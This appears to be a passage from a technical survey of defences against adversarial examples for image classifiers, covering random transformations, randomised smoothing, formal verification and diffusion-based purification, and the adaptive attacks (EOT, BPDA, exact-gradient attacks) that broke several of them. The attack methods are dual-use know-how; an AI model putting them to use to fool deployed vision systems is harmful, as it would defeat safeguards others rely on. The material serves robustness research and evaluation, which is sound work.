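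Athalye and colleagues gave the attacker the missing information. They averaged gradients over random crops (EOT), treated rounding and JPEG compression as the identity when computing gradients (BPDA), and combined the two methods for variation minimisation and quilting. Their attack reduced the strongest defence to 0% accuracy with changes whose l2 length was 1% of the picture's, the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. The best defence had originally kept over 60% of pictures correct at that budget. The new attack also produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time.

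Athalye and colleagues used a different network, InceptionV3, but they first reproduced the original results on it, so the change of network is unlikely to explain the collapse. They give the root-mean-square budget as 0.05 in one place and 0.005 in another. The smaller number fits a 1% change better, since the root-mean-square pixel value of a typical picture is around 0.5.

The earlier tests had shown that the transformations destroy changes that were made without accounting for them. Other changes survive. For example, JPEG keeps coarse patterns, so an attacker who knows this can build the perturbation from them.

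### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, relied on randomness alone. Their defence enlarges a picture of 299 × 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 × 331. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The defence needs no retraining and lowers accuracy on clean pictures only slightly. On 5,000 clean pictures that the undefended networks all classified correctly, the defended networks were 97.3% to 99.3% accurate.

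They tested three attackers. The first did not know about the defence, the second optimised against one fixed combination of size and position, and the third optimised against 21 fixed combinations at once. The table gives the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3 network.

| Attack | Defence unknown | One combination | 21 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
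| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The attack that was weakest against an ordinary network did the most damage against this defence. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimum-change attacks, so they usually stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight shift of the picture can undo the error. Xie and colleagues found that a one-pixel shift was enough. When they optimised DeepFool against three of the four positions of a picture in a frame one pixel larger, the network still classified 97.2% of the altered pictures correctly in the fourth. The high figures in the table are therefore due more to how minimum-change attacks work than to the strength of the defence.

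*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second among 107 entries in a public contest at NIPS 2017. The combination scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone. The score was the share of correct answers across a common pool of 156 attacks, so it did not measure how well the defence would withstand an attack designed for it.

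Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 combinations but called it "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues showed that EOT doesn't need to cover them all, because the combinations are so similar that a change that fools a random sample of them will usually fool the rest. Their attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, with a budget of about 8/255 instead of 10/255.

That attack used more computation than it needed, with 30 random draws in each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradient computations per picture. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, broke the same defence on every picture with 200 steps and one draw per step. They broke Guo and colleagues' defence 99.0% of the time with 1,000 gradient computations instead of 30,000. Each step of an ordinary attack uses a new draw, so many small steps average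 over the randomness without any special technique. When a defence varies this little, EOT isn't essential, though it lets the attacker choose the step size less carefully.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

If too little randomness is the problem, a defender can add more. In 2019 Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which draws several operations from a pool of about 25, gives each one random settings and applies them in random order. The pool includes noise, blurring, colour changes, JPEG compression and cropping. They claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences on ImageNet. This ratio is hard to judge without the baseline, since 24 times an accuracy of 1% is only 24%.

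Raff and colleagues attacked BaRT with BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and using its gradient in place of the real one. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, by Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, shows that these imitations were poor. Each output pixel of the network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further. It was also trained on unaltered images, but during an attack it received images that other transformations had already altered. Because the attack applied several imitations in sequence, one bad gradient could spoil the whole calculation.

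Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT because its inventors could not release their code or trained weights. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. The rebuilt defence had 88.1% accuracy on clean images and 52.3% under the original kind of attack. Treating every transformation as the identity reduced accuracy under attack to 36.5%. Using the true gradient wherever one existed, and the imitations only elsewhere, reduced it to 25.2%.

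A second test used a version of BaRT with only differentiable transformations, so the attacker could compute every gradient exactly. The attack with exact gradients left 26.1% accuracy, whereas the attack that used imitations of the transformations left 65.3%. About 39 points of apparent robustness therefore came from the attacker's poor approximations.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type. They used 33 differentiable transformations and searched automatically for the settings that gave the highest robust accuracy. On Imagenette, the defence's accuracy was 89.0% on clean pictures, 70.8% under the usual EOT attack and 6.3% under their own attack.

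The new attack differs from the usual one in three ways:

- It averages the logits over the random draws before computing the loss, and uses the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival instead of cross-entropy. Because cross-entropy goes flat when the network is confidently right, the usual average gives most weight to draws that the attack already fools.
- It gives less weight to gradients that pass through the more complicated branches of the network, a technique that other researchers had developed for transfer attacks.
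- It combines several momentum terms, some with longer memories than others, to smooth out the noise between steps.

All three changes contributed. Accuracy under attack was 51% without momentum and 23% with only the new momentum rule.

On CIFAR-10 the new attack improved much less on the usual one. At a budget of 8/255, the same type of defence kept 33.8% accuracy under the usual attack and 29.9% under the new one. Random transformations may therefore give small images some real protection, although a better attack could still lower the accuracy further. In the same comparison, ordinary adversarial training did better on both datasets, with 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette.

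Combining randomisation with adversarial training did not beat adversarial training alone. Training the randomised network on adversarial examples raised its robust accuracy to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette. The attack used in training took 50 steps, whereas the full attack needs more than 1,000 before its success rate levels off. The network therefore probably learned to resist only weak examples, and training with the full attack would take far too much computation.

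### Why a well-trained network loses the protection

Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks on random transformations worked best when their gradient estimates varied least from one draw to the next. But attackers can average this variation away, so it only slows them down. A transformation gives lasting protection only if it also changes the system's answers.

This conflicts with the defender's need for the classifier to give the same answer on a clean picture whichever transformation it draws. If the classifier gives the same answer for every draw as it would without the defence, any change that fools the undefended classifier also fools the defended one. Gao and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and invariance, and prove that it holds in a simple model.

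In their model, the input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier picks the class from the sign of the input. The attacker can move the input by up to ε. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. The table applies their formulas to ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

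| System | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, same classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained classifier, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The random shift initially lowers the classifier's accuracy but makes its remaining correct answers harder for an attack to change. Retraining moves the decision boundary to compensate for the average shift, which recovers some accuracy but loses some robustness. A majority vote over many draws cancels the remaining randomness, so the system behaves exactly as it did without the defence. According to the theorem, the robustness the defence provides in this setting strictly falls as invariance rises.

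Gao and colleagues measure robustness as a share of the inputs that the system originally got right, as in the third column. Robust accuracy is more commonly measured over all inputs, and by that measure the defence never helps in this example. The third column shows a gain because the random shift first turns many of the more vulnerable correct answers into errors.

A model with one input number and two symmetrical classes cannot show how large the effect is for photographs. Gao and colleagues also report that, in experiments on Imagenette, fine-tuning a network on transformed pictures lowered its robustness under the defence. The general argument doesn't depend on that simple model, but it applies fully only when a network is perfectly invariant to the transformation. A transformation may leave a real network's output unchanged on clean pictures but change it on adversarial ones, and every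 defence of this type depends on that difference.

Some older results fit the trade-off only partly. Xie and colleagues also tried random brightness changes as a defence, using the same range that the networks had seen in training. Against a Carlini-Wagner attacker who did not know about the defence, Inception-v3 classified only 34.5% of pictures correctly with brightness changes, compared with 96.9% with resizing and padding. This gap could exist because the network was familiar with the brightness changes, or because they leave every pixel in place. In Guo and colleagues' first test, cropping worked best even though the network had been trained on random crops. Familiarity can help against an unaware attacker because the network makes fewer mistakes on the transformed pictures.

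### The best case for randomness

Random preprocessing takes little computation, works with networks that are already trained and stops many attacks not designed to counter it. Sharad and colleagues tested it on ImageNet against nine such attacks. Rounding pixel values to five bits left an average of 30.6% of the altered images correctly classified. Adding random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value before rounding raised this to 68.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 69.4% to 63.0%. Noise alone gave 67.8%, with slightly higher accuracy on unaltered images, so nearly all of the benefit came from the noise.

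This advantage depends on attackers not preparing for random changes. But some transfer attacks already use randomly resized, padded or recoloured copies of the picture, so they allow for some of the transformations a defender might choose. One of these attacks came from researchers who had proposed random resizing and padding as a defence.

Attackers who know about the defence still have to do more work. Sharad and colleagues gave each of 100 ImageNet pictures a random target class and counted the steps that an adaptive attack needed. Against deterministic rounding, the attack needed fewer than 20 steps to give the target class a probability of 0.8. With random noise of up to 0.1 added before rounding, it needed about 45 steps to reach even 0.6, and with noise of up to 0.2 it needed about 140. The researchers suggest that this delay may be enough protection when an attacker has to produce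 adversarial examples in real time. The extra steps matter little to an attacker who can prepare a picture in advance, and Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten times as long does not make a defence more robust.

The size of the change is better evidence, because an attack's budget limits it directly. High-confidence adversarial examples needed a change of less than 2% of the picture's length as a vector against the deterministic defences, but more than 2.5% with noise of up to 0.1 and more than 3.5% with noise of up to 0.2. This is a modest gain, and stronger noise also lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

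Randomness may be more useful against attackers who can only query the system, since each query is answered using a different random draw. In slides presenting the 2022 paper, Gao says that random preprocessing still makes black-box attacks harder but is otherwise not promising. Gao suggests using randomness to choose between separate problems for the attacker, such as independent patches of a picture or different kinds of input, so that a change that solves one does not help with the others. This would avoid the weakness of random resizing, where every draw gives the attacker nearly the same problem. But each patch or kind of input would need to contain enough information for a correct answer, and a 90 × 90 crop often does not.

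## Randomised smoothing: noise with a proven guarantee

Like the random transformations above, randomised smoothing takes a vote over random versions of a picture. Those transformations come with no proof of how large a change they can withstand, but randomised smoothing uses only Gaussian noise, which is simple enough to allow one. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues gave the first guarantee for this method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then derived the largest guarantee that can be proved from the vote shares alone.

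### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest.

Here η is random noise, with each entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. So g returns the answer that f gives most often to noisy copies of the picture.

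Suppose f labels noisy copies of x as "cat" with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then g answers "cat" for every altered picture x + δ with

‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius, the distance within which the answer provably cannot change. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. For p = 0.999, it is 3.09, and the same noise gives a radius of about 1.55.

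If we also know that no other class has a probability above q, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, the radius increases from 0.64 to 0.73.

### Why the theorem holds

The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and the attacker's change δ shifts the whole cloud without altering its shape. If p = 0.9, we know only that f answers "cat" on 90% of the original cloud, so the proof has to cover the worst classifier for which that is true.

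That classifier labels 10% of the original cloud "dog", and those points make up as much of the shifted cloud as possible. They are the points where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and labels everything beyond it "dog".

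This reduces the problem to one dimension. The boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64. A shift of 0.5 leaves the centre of the cloud 0.14 short of the boundary, with 61% of the cloud still on the "cat" side. That share falls to half at a shift of 0.64. Since no classifier with p = 0.9 can do worse, "cat" keeps its majority under any smaller shift. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier has the same p and changes its answer just beyond 0.64.

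The two-number classifier has a flat boundary at an l2 distance of 0.111 from the input (0.5, 0.2). With σ = 0.5, about 58.8% of noisy copies stay on the "cat" side, and the formula gives a certified radius of 0.111, which matches the true distance exactly. Smoothing has added no robustness, though, because a smoothed linear classifier makes the same decisions as the original. Smoothing can make a neural network more robust because the network's errors near a picture may occupy small pockets. An attacker can find such a pocket, but too few noisy copies fall inside it to change the majority vote.

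The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 length of about 28. A network trained only on clean pictures would often misclassify the noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy pictures.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

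1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many give that answer.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it to calculate the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "cat", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.63, almost the ideal 0.64. With only 100 copies, 90 of them labelled "cat", the bound would be about 0.78 and the radius 0.38.

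The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. With 10,000 copies and the same σ, the maximum is 1.6. Certifying a larger radius takes many more samples or stronger noise, and stronger noise hides more of the picture.

The 99.9% confidence applies to each picture separately, so a test on 10,000 pictures could produce about ten radii that are too large.

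Giving an answer without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture. It abstains when no class is clearly ahead, which happened on 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make the system abstain much more often. In the example with p = 0.9, a change of length 0.6 is inside the certified radius but could reduce the "cat" share to 53%. With 100 copies, the system would then almost always abstain. The guarantee rules out a change in the ideal vote, but an attacker could still easily evade a filter that lets pictures through whenever it abstains.

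### From l2 to l-infinity

The theorem covers changes up to a certain l2 length, whereas many of the attacks described earlier have an l-infinity budget. If an attacker can change each of d values by up to ε, the l2 length of the change can reach ε√d. For a budget of 8/255, this is the 1.74 calculated earlier for a 32 × 32 colour picture, and about 12.2 for a 224 × 224 colour picture.

With σ = 0.5, even a top-class probability of 0.999 gives a radius of only 1.55, short of the 1.74 needed. Dividing this radius by √d converts it back to a per-pixel guarantee of about 7/255 on the small picture but only 1/255 on the large one. To certify 8/255 on the large picture with 100,000 samples, σ would need to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

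Other kinds of noise do not solve this problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise which gives an l-infinity guarantee for every base classifier must grow in proportion to ε√d on nearly every pixel. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that, within a broad family, no noise improves on Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), the limit applies to methods that use only the probability of a correct answer under noise, so more information about the base classifier could give a better certificate.

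Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise. This helps with a fixed l2 radius. But a change of 8/255 to every pixel value has four times the l2 length at the higher resolution, so for l-infinity the larger picture at best gives no advantage.

### What a certificate leaves open

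The guarantee covers only changes within a ball in one norm, so a change that a person would overlook or consider harmless can fall outside it. The white sticker from the first section, for example, has an l2 length of about 13.9, far larger than any radius discussed here. An l2 radius of 1.0 allows one value to change from black to white, or 1,000 values to change by eight steps each. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, each value can change by less than one step.

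A certified answer can also be wrong. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has an infinite certified radius around every picture but is right only about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the system classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends reading certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy, because a constant classifier keeps the same score at every radius. For a new picture whose correct label is unknown, the certificate shows only that the answer is stable.

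A certificate can be useful even if someone has already altered the picture. If the system certifies the altered copy to a radius of 0.6 and the attacker's change was smaller than that, the smoothed classifier would have given the original the same label.

### Denoised smoothing

Training a network for each noise level takes a lot of computation, and such networks are less accurate on clean pictures. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead removes the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model to remove the noise. This kind of model, normally used to generate images, learns to recover pictures from many levels of noise.

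The noise has to match a level that the diffusion model was trained on. At each level, the model's input is √α times the picture plus noise with variance 1 − α. The noisy copy used for smoothing has noise of variance σ², so the right level satisfies σ² = (1 − α)/α. Diffusion models usually scale pixels from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles the size of any change, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1.0 and α is one half. The defence multiplies the noisy copy by √α, denoises it once and classifies the result. It repeats this with new noise for each vote.

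The guarantee carries over because the theorem applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a network. It holds even if the attacker knows the weights of both models, the noise level and the whole procedure. It also doesn't depend on depriving the attacker of useful gradients, because the proof covers every change shorter than R, however the attacker finds it. DiffPure, the similar defence mentioned earlier, has no such proof.

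A real system votes over perhaps 100 random draws of noise, not all possible noise, so the attacker must not know the draws in advance, as with other randomised defences. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each answer has up to a 0.1% chance of differing from the ideal vote, the chance of at least one such answer in 1,000 submissions could be as high as 63% under the guarantee, though it would usually be much lower.

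Denoising in a single step worked better than running the usual diffusion process, which adds fresh noise at every step and can introduce details that belong to another class. A deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, it raised an ordinary network's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, but needed 35 passes through the diffusion model instead of one.

Training on many noise levels also helped. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly classified 72.3% of pictures denoised by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1% of those denoised by a model trained only on that noise level.

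### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably between 2019 and 2022. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) re-measures the diffusion method and proposes choosing the noise level separately for each picture. A smoothed model first chooses the level, and the final radius is the smaller of the radii for that choice and for the classification. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures certified at three l2 radii, and the clean accuracy of the model used at radius 1.0.

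| System | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 77.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| The same method, as re-measured by Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, noise chosen per picture | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The first three rows use the best noise level tested for each radius. The comparison at radius 0.5 is not quite fair, because Carlini and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and Sun and colleagues did not test that noise level on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, Carlini and colleagues' figure was 67.8%.

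The newer method, which chooses the noise for each picture, improved on earlier methods that do this, but not on the best fixed noise level. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified more pictures at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. However, the newer method covers a wider range of radii with one system, since a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies nothing at a radius of 2.0.

Part of the rise since 2019 comes from larger models and more training data. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had 305 million parameters and was 88.6% accurate without the defence. But extra data is not essential. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on that dataset and fine-tuned on denoised pictures certified 63.8% of pictures at radius 0.5. A larger network pretrained on more data, without fine-tuning, certified 63.0%, and Cohen and colleagues' method had certified 43%. Diffusion models help less at large radii. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, the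 diffusion method certified 13.1% of pictures, while an older method had certified 23.4%.

Certification remains slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 test pictures at over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Diffusion models make each vote slower. At the 825 CIFAR-10 pictures per second that Carlini and colleagues report, 100,000 votes take about two minutes. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that DensePure, which denoises in many steps, took up to 52 minutes for one ImageNet picture with only 10,000 noisy copies.

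Lei and colleagues train one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. They report an 85-fold reduction in computation and certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than Carlini and colleagues'. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from following the noise through a linear approximation of the network, an approximation that plain sampling does not need.

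### Comparison with formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove that a given network, without added noise, keeps its answer under every change within a budget. For the two-number classifier with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.25. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.45 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the answer is always "cat". With a budget of 0.1, the lowest score is −0.1, and the input that produces it is a counterexample.

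In a deep network, ranges calculated this way can become too wide, because they include combinations of values that no real input produces. Verifiers therefore split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. α,β-CROWN combines this splitting with tighter bounds computed on graphics processors. It won the 2026 contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

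Unlike smoothing, this approach works directly with l-infinity budgets and has no sampling error. Its main weakness is that it is hard to scale to large networks. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown exact methods to work on networks with more than about 100,000 units. The 2026 contest included vision transformers and a VGG-16 network, with a limit of six hours per benchmark, or 3.6 minutes per question for a benchmark of 100 questions. Researchers also train networks to make l-infinity proofs easier, and *CTBENCH* (2024) compares these training methods.

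These proofs also have a gap, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round at every step. Ladner and colleagues note that whether a counterexample very close to the decision boundary is valid can depend on the software that runs the network.

Another deterministic approach limits how fast the network's scores can change. If a score cannot change by more than K per unit of l2 distance, a positive score of s gives a radius of s/K. For the two-number classifier this is 0.4/√13, again 0.111. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks of up to two billion parameters with this limit. Each certificate holds with certainty and needs no noisy copies, but smoothing still certifies more pictures. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, their best network certified 22.4% of pictures, with 41.0% clean accuracy. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where their best network certified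 55.8% at radius 0.42, while Carlini and colleagues' best smoothed system certified 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5.

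## Reconstructing the input with generative models

Cropping, rounding and random noise alter a picture without regard to what it shows. A purification defence uses a generative model trained on ordinary pictures to rebuild the input, and the classifier sees only the rebuilt version. The case for doing this rests on four premises, and each is open to an objection:

1. Adversarial inputs lie off the distribution of natural images. This is plausible for faint static on a clear sky, but an attacker can restrict the search to changes that look natural, and classifiers also make mistakes on natural-looking pictures.
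2. A generative model captures that distribution. Real models capture only part of it, and the reconstruction loses or alters whatever they miss, such as small print.
3. Moving the input back to the distribution restores its class. The natural-looking picture that the model arrives at may belong to a different class.
4. The attacker cannot steer the move. The reconstruction depends on the input, so an attacker who knows the model can search for an input whose reconstruction fools the classifier.

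### Defense-GAN and PixelDefend

Defense-GAN, which Pouya Samangouei and colleagues published in 2018, uses a generator G that turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). After training on clean pictures, the generator should produce only pictures of that kind. The defence then handles an input x as follows:

1. Draw several random lists z.
2. Adjust each list by gradient descent to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖₂².
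3. Keep the list whose picture ends up closest to x.
4. Classify G(z) and discard x.

If the generator cannot produce the attacker's perturbation, the reconstruction cannot contain it. But the generator can produce images that the classifier gets wrong, and Athalye and colleagues used such images to attack Defense-GAN on MNIST. The defence kept 55% accuracy only because its imperfect generator and search did not return these images exactly, so a more exact reconstruction would have made it weaker.

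PixelDefend, published the same year by Yang Song and colleagues, uses a model that gives the probability of each pixel value given the values before it. The defence goes through the picture in order, replacing each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance. If the received value is 120 and the limit is 16, the new value must be between 104 and 136. A CIFAR-10 picture takes 3,072 such choices, each depending on the earlier ones, so the calculation is very hard to differentiate.

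PixelDefend limits how much it can change each image. This preserves the picture's content, but it also keeps the output close to the input, so an attacker can treat the defence as the identity function when computing gradients (BPDA). Athalye and colleagues used this method with a perturbation budget of 8/255 to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

### How DiffPure works

DiffPure replaced these generators with a diffusion model. The noisy version of a picture x at time t is

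xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · η,

where η is standard normal noise and ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. During training, a network n sees xₜ and t and learns to predict η by minimising the average of ‖η − n(xₜ, t)‖₂². Rearranging the first formula then gives an estimate of the clean picture in a single step, as in denoised smoothing:

x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ.

DiffPure instead removes the noise gradually. In the version with separate time steps, each step is

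xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · η′,

where βₜ is a small number that sets how much noise step t involves, and η′ is fresh noise. The defence chooses a time t*, jumps straight to the noisy picture at that time, applies the reverse step until t reaches zero, and classifies the result. Its randomness therefore has two sources: the noise added at the start and the noise added during denoising.

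For CIFAR-10, t* is a tenth of the full range, or 100 of 1,000 steps. With the usual noise schedule, ᾱ is then about 0.90. Relative to the picture, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about 43/255, roughly five times the usual attack budget of 8/255.

### Choosing the noise level

The DiffPure paper proves that the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures become more alike as the noise grows. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out that this does not guarantee that the reconstruction belongs to the original class.

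In a simplified version of their illustration, every natural picture is a single number, +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. An attacker changes a cat from 1 to 0.9, and the classifier misclassifies it. The defence adds noise with standard deviation σ, and an ideal denoiser then returns whichever of +1 and −1 is nearer. The table gives the chance that the denoiser turns the cat into a dog.

| Noise σ | Unaltered cat (1.0) | Altered cat (0.9) |
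|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 32.6% |

Adding more noise reduces the attack's relative effect, but it also moves both chances closer to 50%. Too little noise is also a problem in real photographs, which vary in many small ways. A denoiser that expects little noise makes only small corrections and may leave most of the perturbation in place.

DiffPure's noise is also too weak to hide a full-budget perturbation. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 1.74, about ten standard deviations of the noise in the direction of the change. Someone who knew the change could almost always tell noisy copies of the altered picture from noisy copies of the original. Reducing the gap to one standard deviation would take noise with a standard deviation of 1.74, well over the full range from black to white. The theorem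 still holds, since it guarantees only that the gap shrinks. But DiffPure's robustness at this budget must come mainly from the denoiser or from the attacker's inability to predict the random draws.

### What remained under stronger attacks

The DiffPure paper reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. Its evaluation computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory but, as Nguyen and colleagues note, gives only approximate gradients and can overstate robustness. In their 2023 re-evaluation of DiffPure, Lee and Kim instead attacked a version of the denoising process with fewer, longer steps.

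*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, by Yiming Liu, Kezhao Liu and colleagues, computes the exact gradient of the whole process. To fit the calculation into memory, the researchers stored only some of the intermediate results and recomputed the others as needed. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on the first 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Attack at 8/255 | Gradients per picture | Accuracy |
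|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.3% |
| 20 steps, one random draw per step | 20 | 69.0% |
| 20 steps, ten draws per step | 200 | 56.0% |
| 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 4,000 | 48.9% |

An attack that uses the exact gradient with one random draw per step leaves accuracy close to the originally claimed figure. Most of the drop therefore came from averaging over more draws (EOT) and taking more steps. Accuracy was still falling at 4,000 gradients, so 48.9% is best read as an upper limit on accuracy under attack.

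Liu and colleagues found that AutoAttack's code accepted an altered picture as adversarial if the defence misclassified it once, even though the next random draw might give the right answer. Their corrected version tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one that the defence classifies correctly least often. This lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy under AutoAttack from 62.1% to 56.3%.

GDMP, a related defence, guides the reconstruction towards the input image. The GDMP paper reported 90.1% robust accuracy, but its evaluation left the diffusion process out of the gradient. Liu and colleagues measured 41.0%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that GDMP is weak partly because guiding the reconstruction towards an adversarial input can restore the perturbation.

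On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, a diffusion purifier kept 46.9% accuracy against a 20-step attack with ten draws per step, and 35.3% against a 200-step attack with 20 draws per step. The longer test took about seven days on eight GPUs for 1,024 images. Liu and colleagues consider this a significant burden for attackers too, but it averages about 80 minutes on one GPU per image. That is a small obstacle for an attacker who needs only one adversarial example, though it makes evaluating a defence seriously difficult.

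### When the attacker knows the random draws

Liu and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of unpredictable noise from that of purification, so they gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would use in the final test. This made the defence deterministic from the attacker's point of view. They tested a variant of DiffPure that used a smaller diffusion network and classified 85.9% of clean pictures correctly.

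| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.4% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| All of it | 16.8% |

The classifier had 0% robust accuracy without purification, so reconstruction by itself let it classify about one attacked picture in six correctly. The other 30 percentage points of robust accuracy depended on the attacker not knowing the noise. A second variant, which adds noise only at the start and denoises deterministically, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise.

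This is strong evidence against the premise that moving an input back to the distribution restores its class. For a given set of random draws, an attacker can find a small change to most pictures that survives the denoiser's reconstruction. The draws differ between runs, so the attacker has to guess which change will work.

DiffPure's true robust accuracy may be higher than 16.8%, because an attacker would not know the random draws of a system with an unpredictable seed. This uncertainty can protect the system if no single perturbation works for most draws. Liu and colleagues argue that this is true of DiffPure. They constructed one perturbation for 128 known sets of draws at once, and it raised the loss much less than a perturbation made for one known set.

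But that test used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and can miss a perturbation that a longer search would find. An attack on the same variant with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, still without knowledge of the draws the defence would use, reduced its accuracy from 47.3% to 41.0%. A gap of about 24 points remains between attackers who know the draws and those who do not, and it is unclear how much of it a better attack would close.

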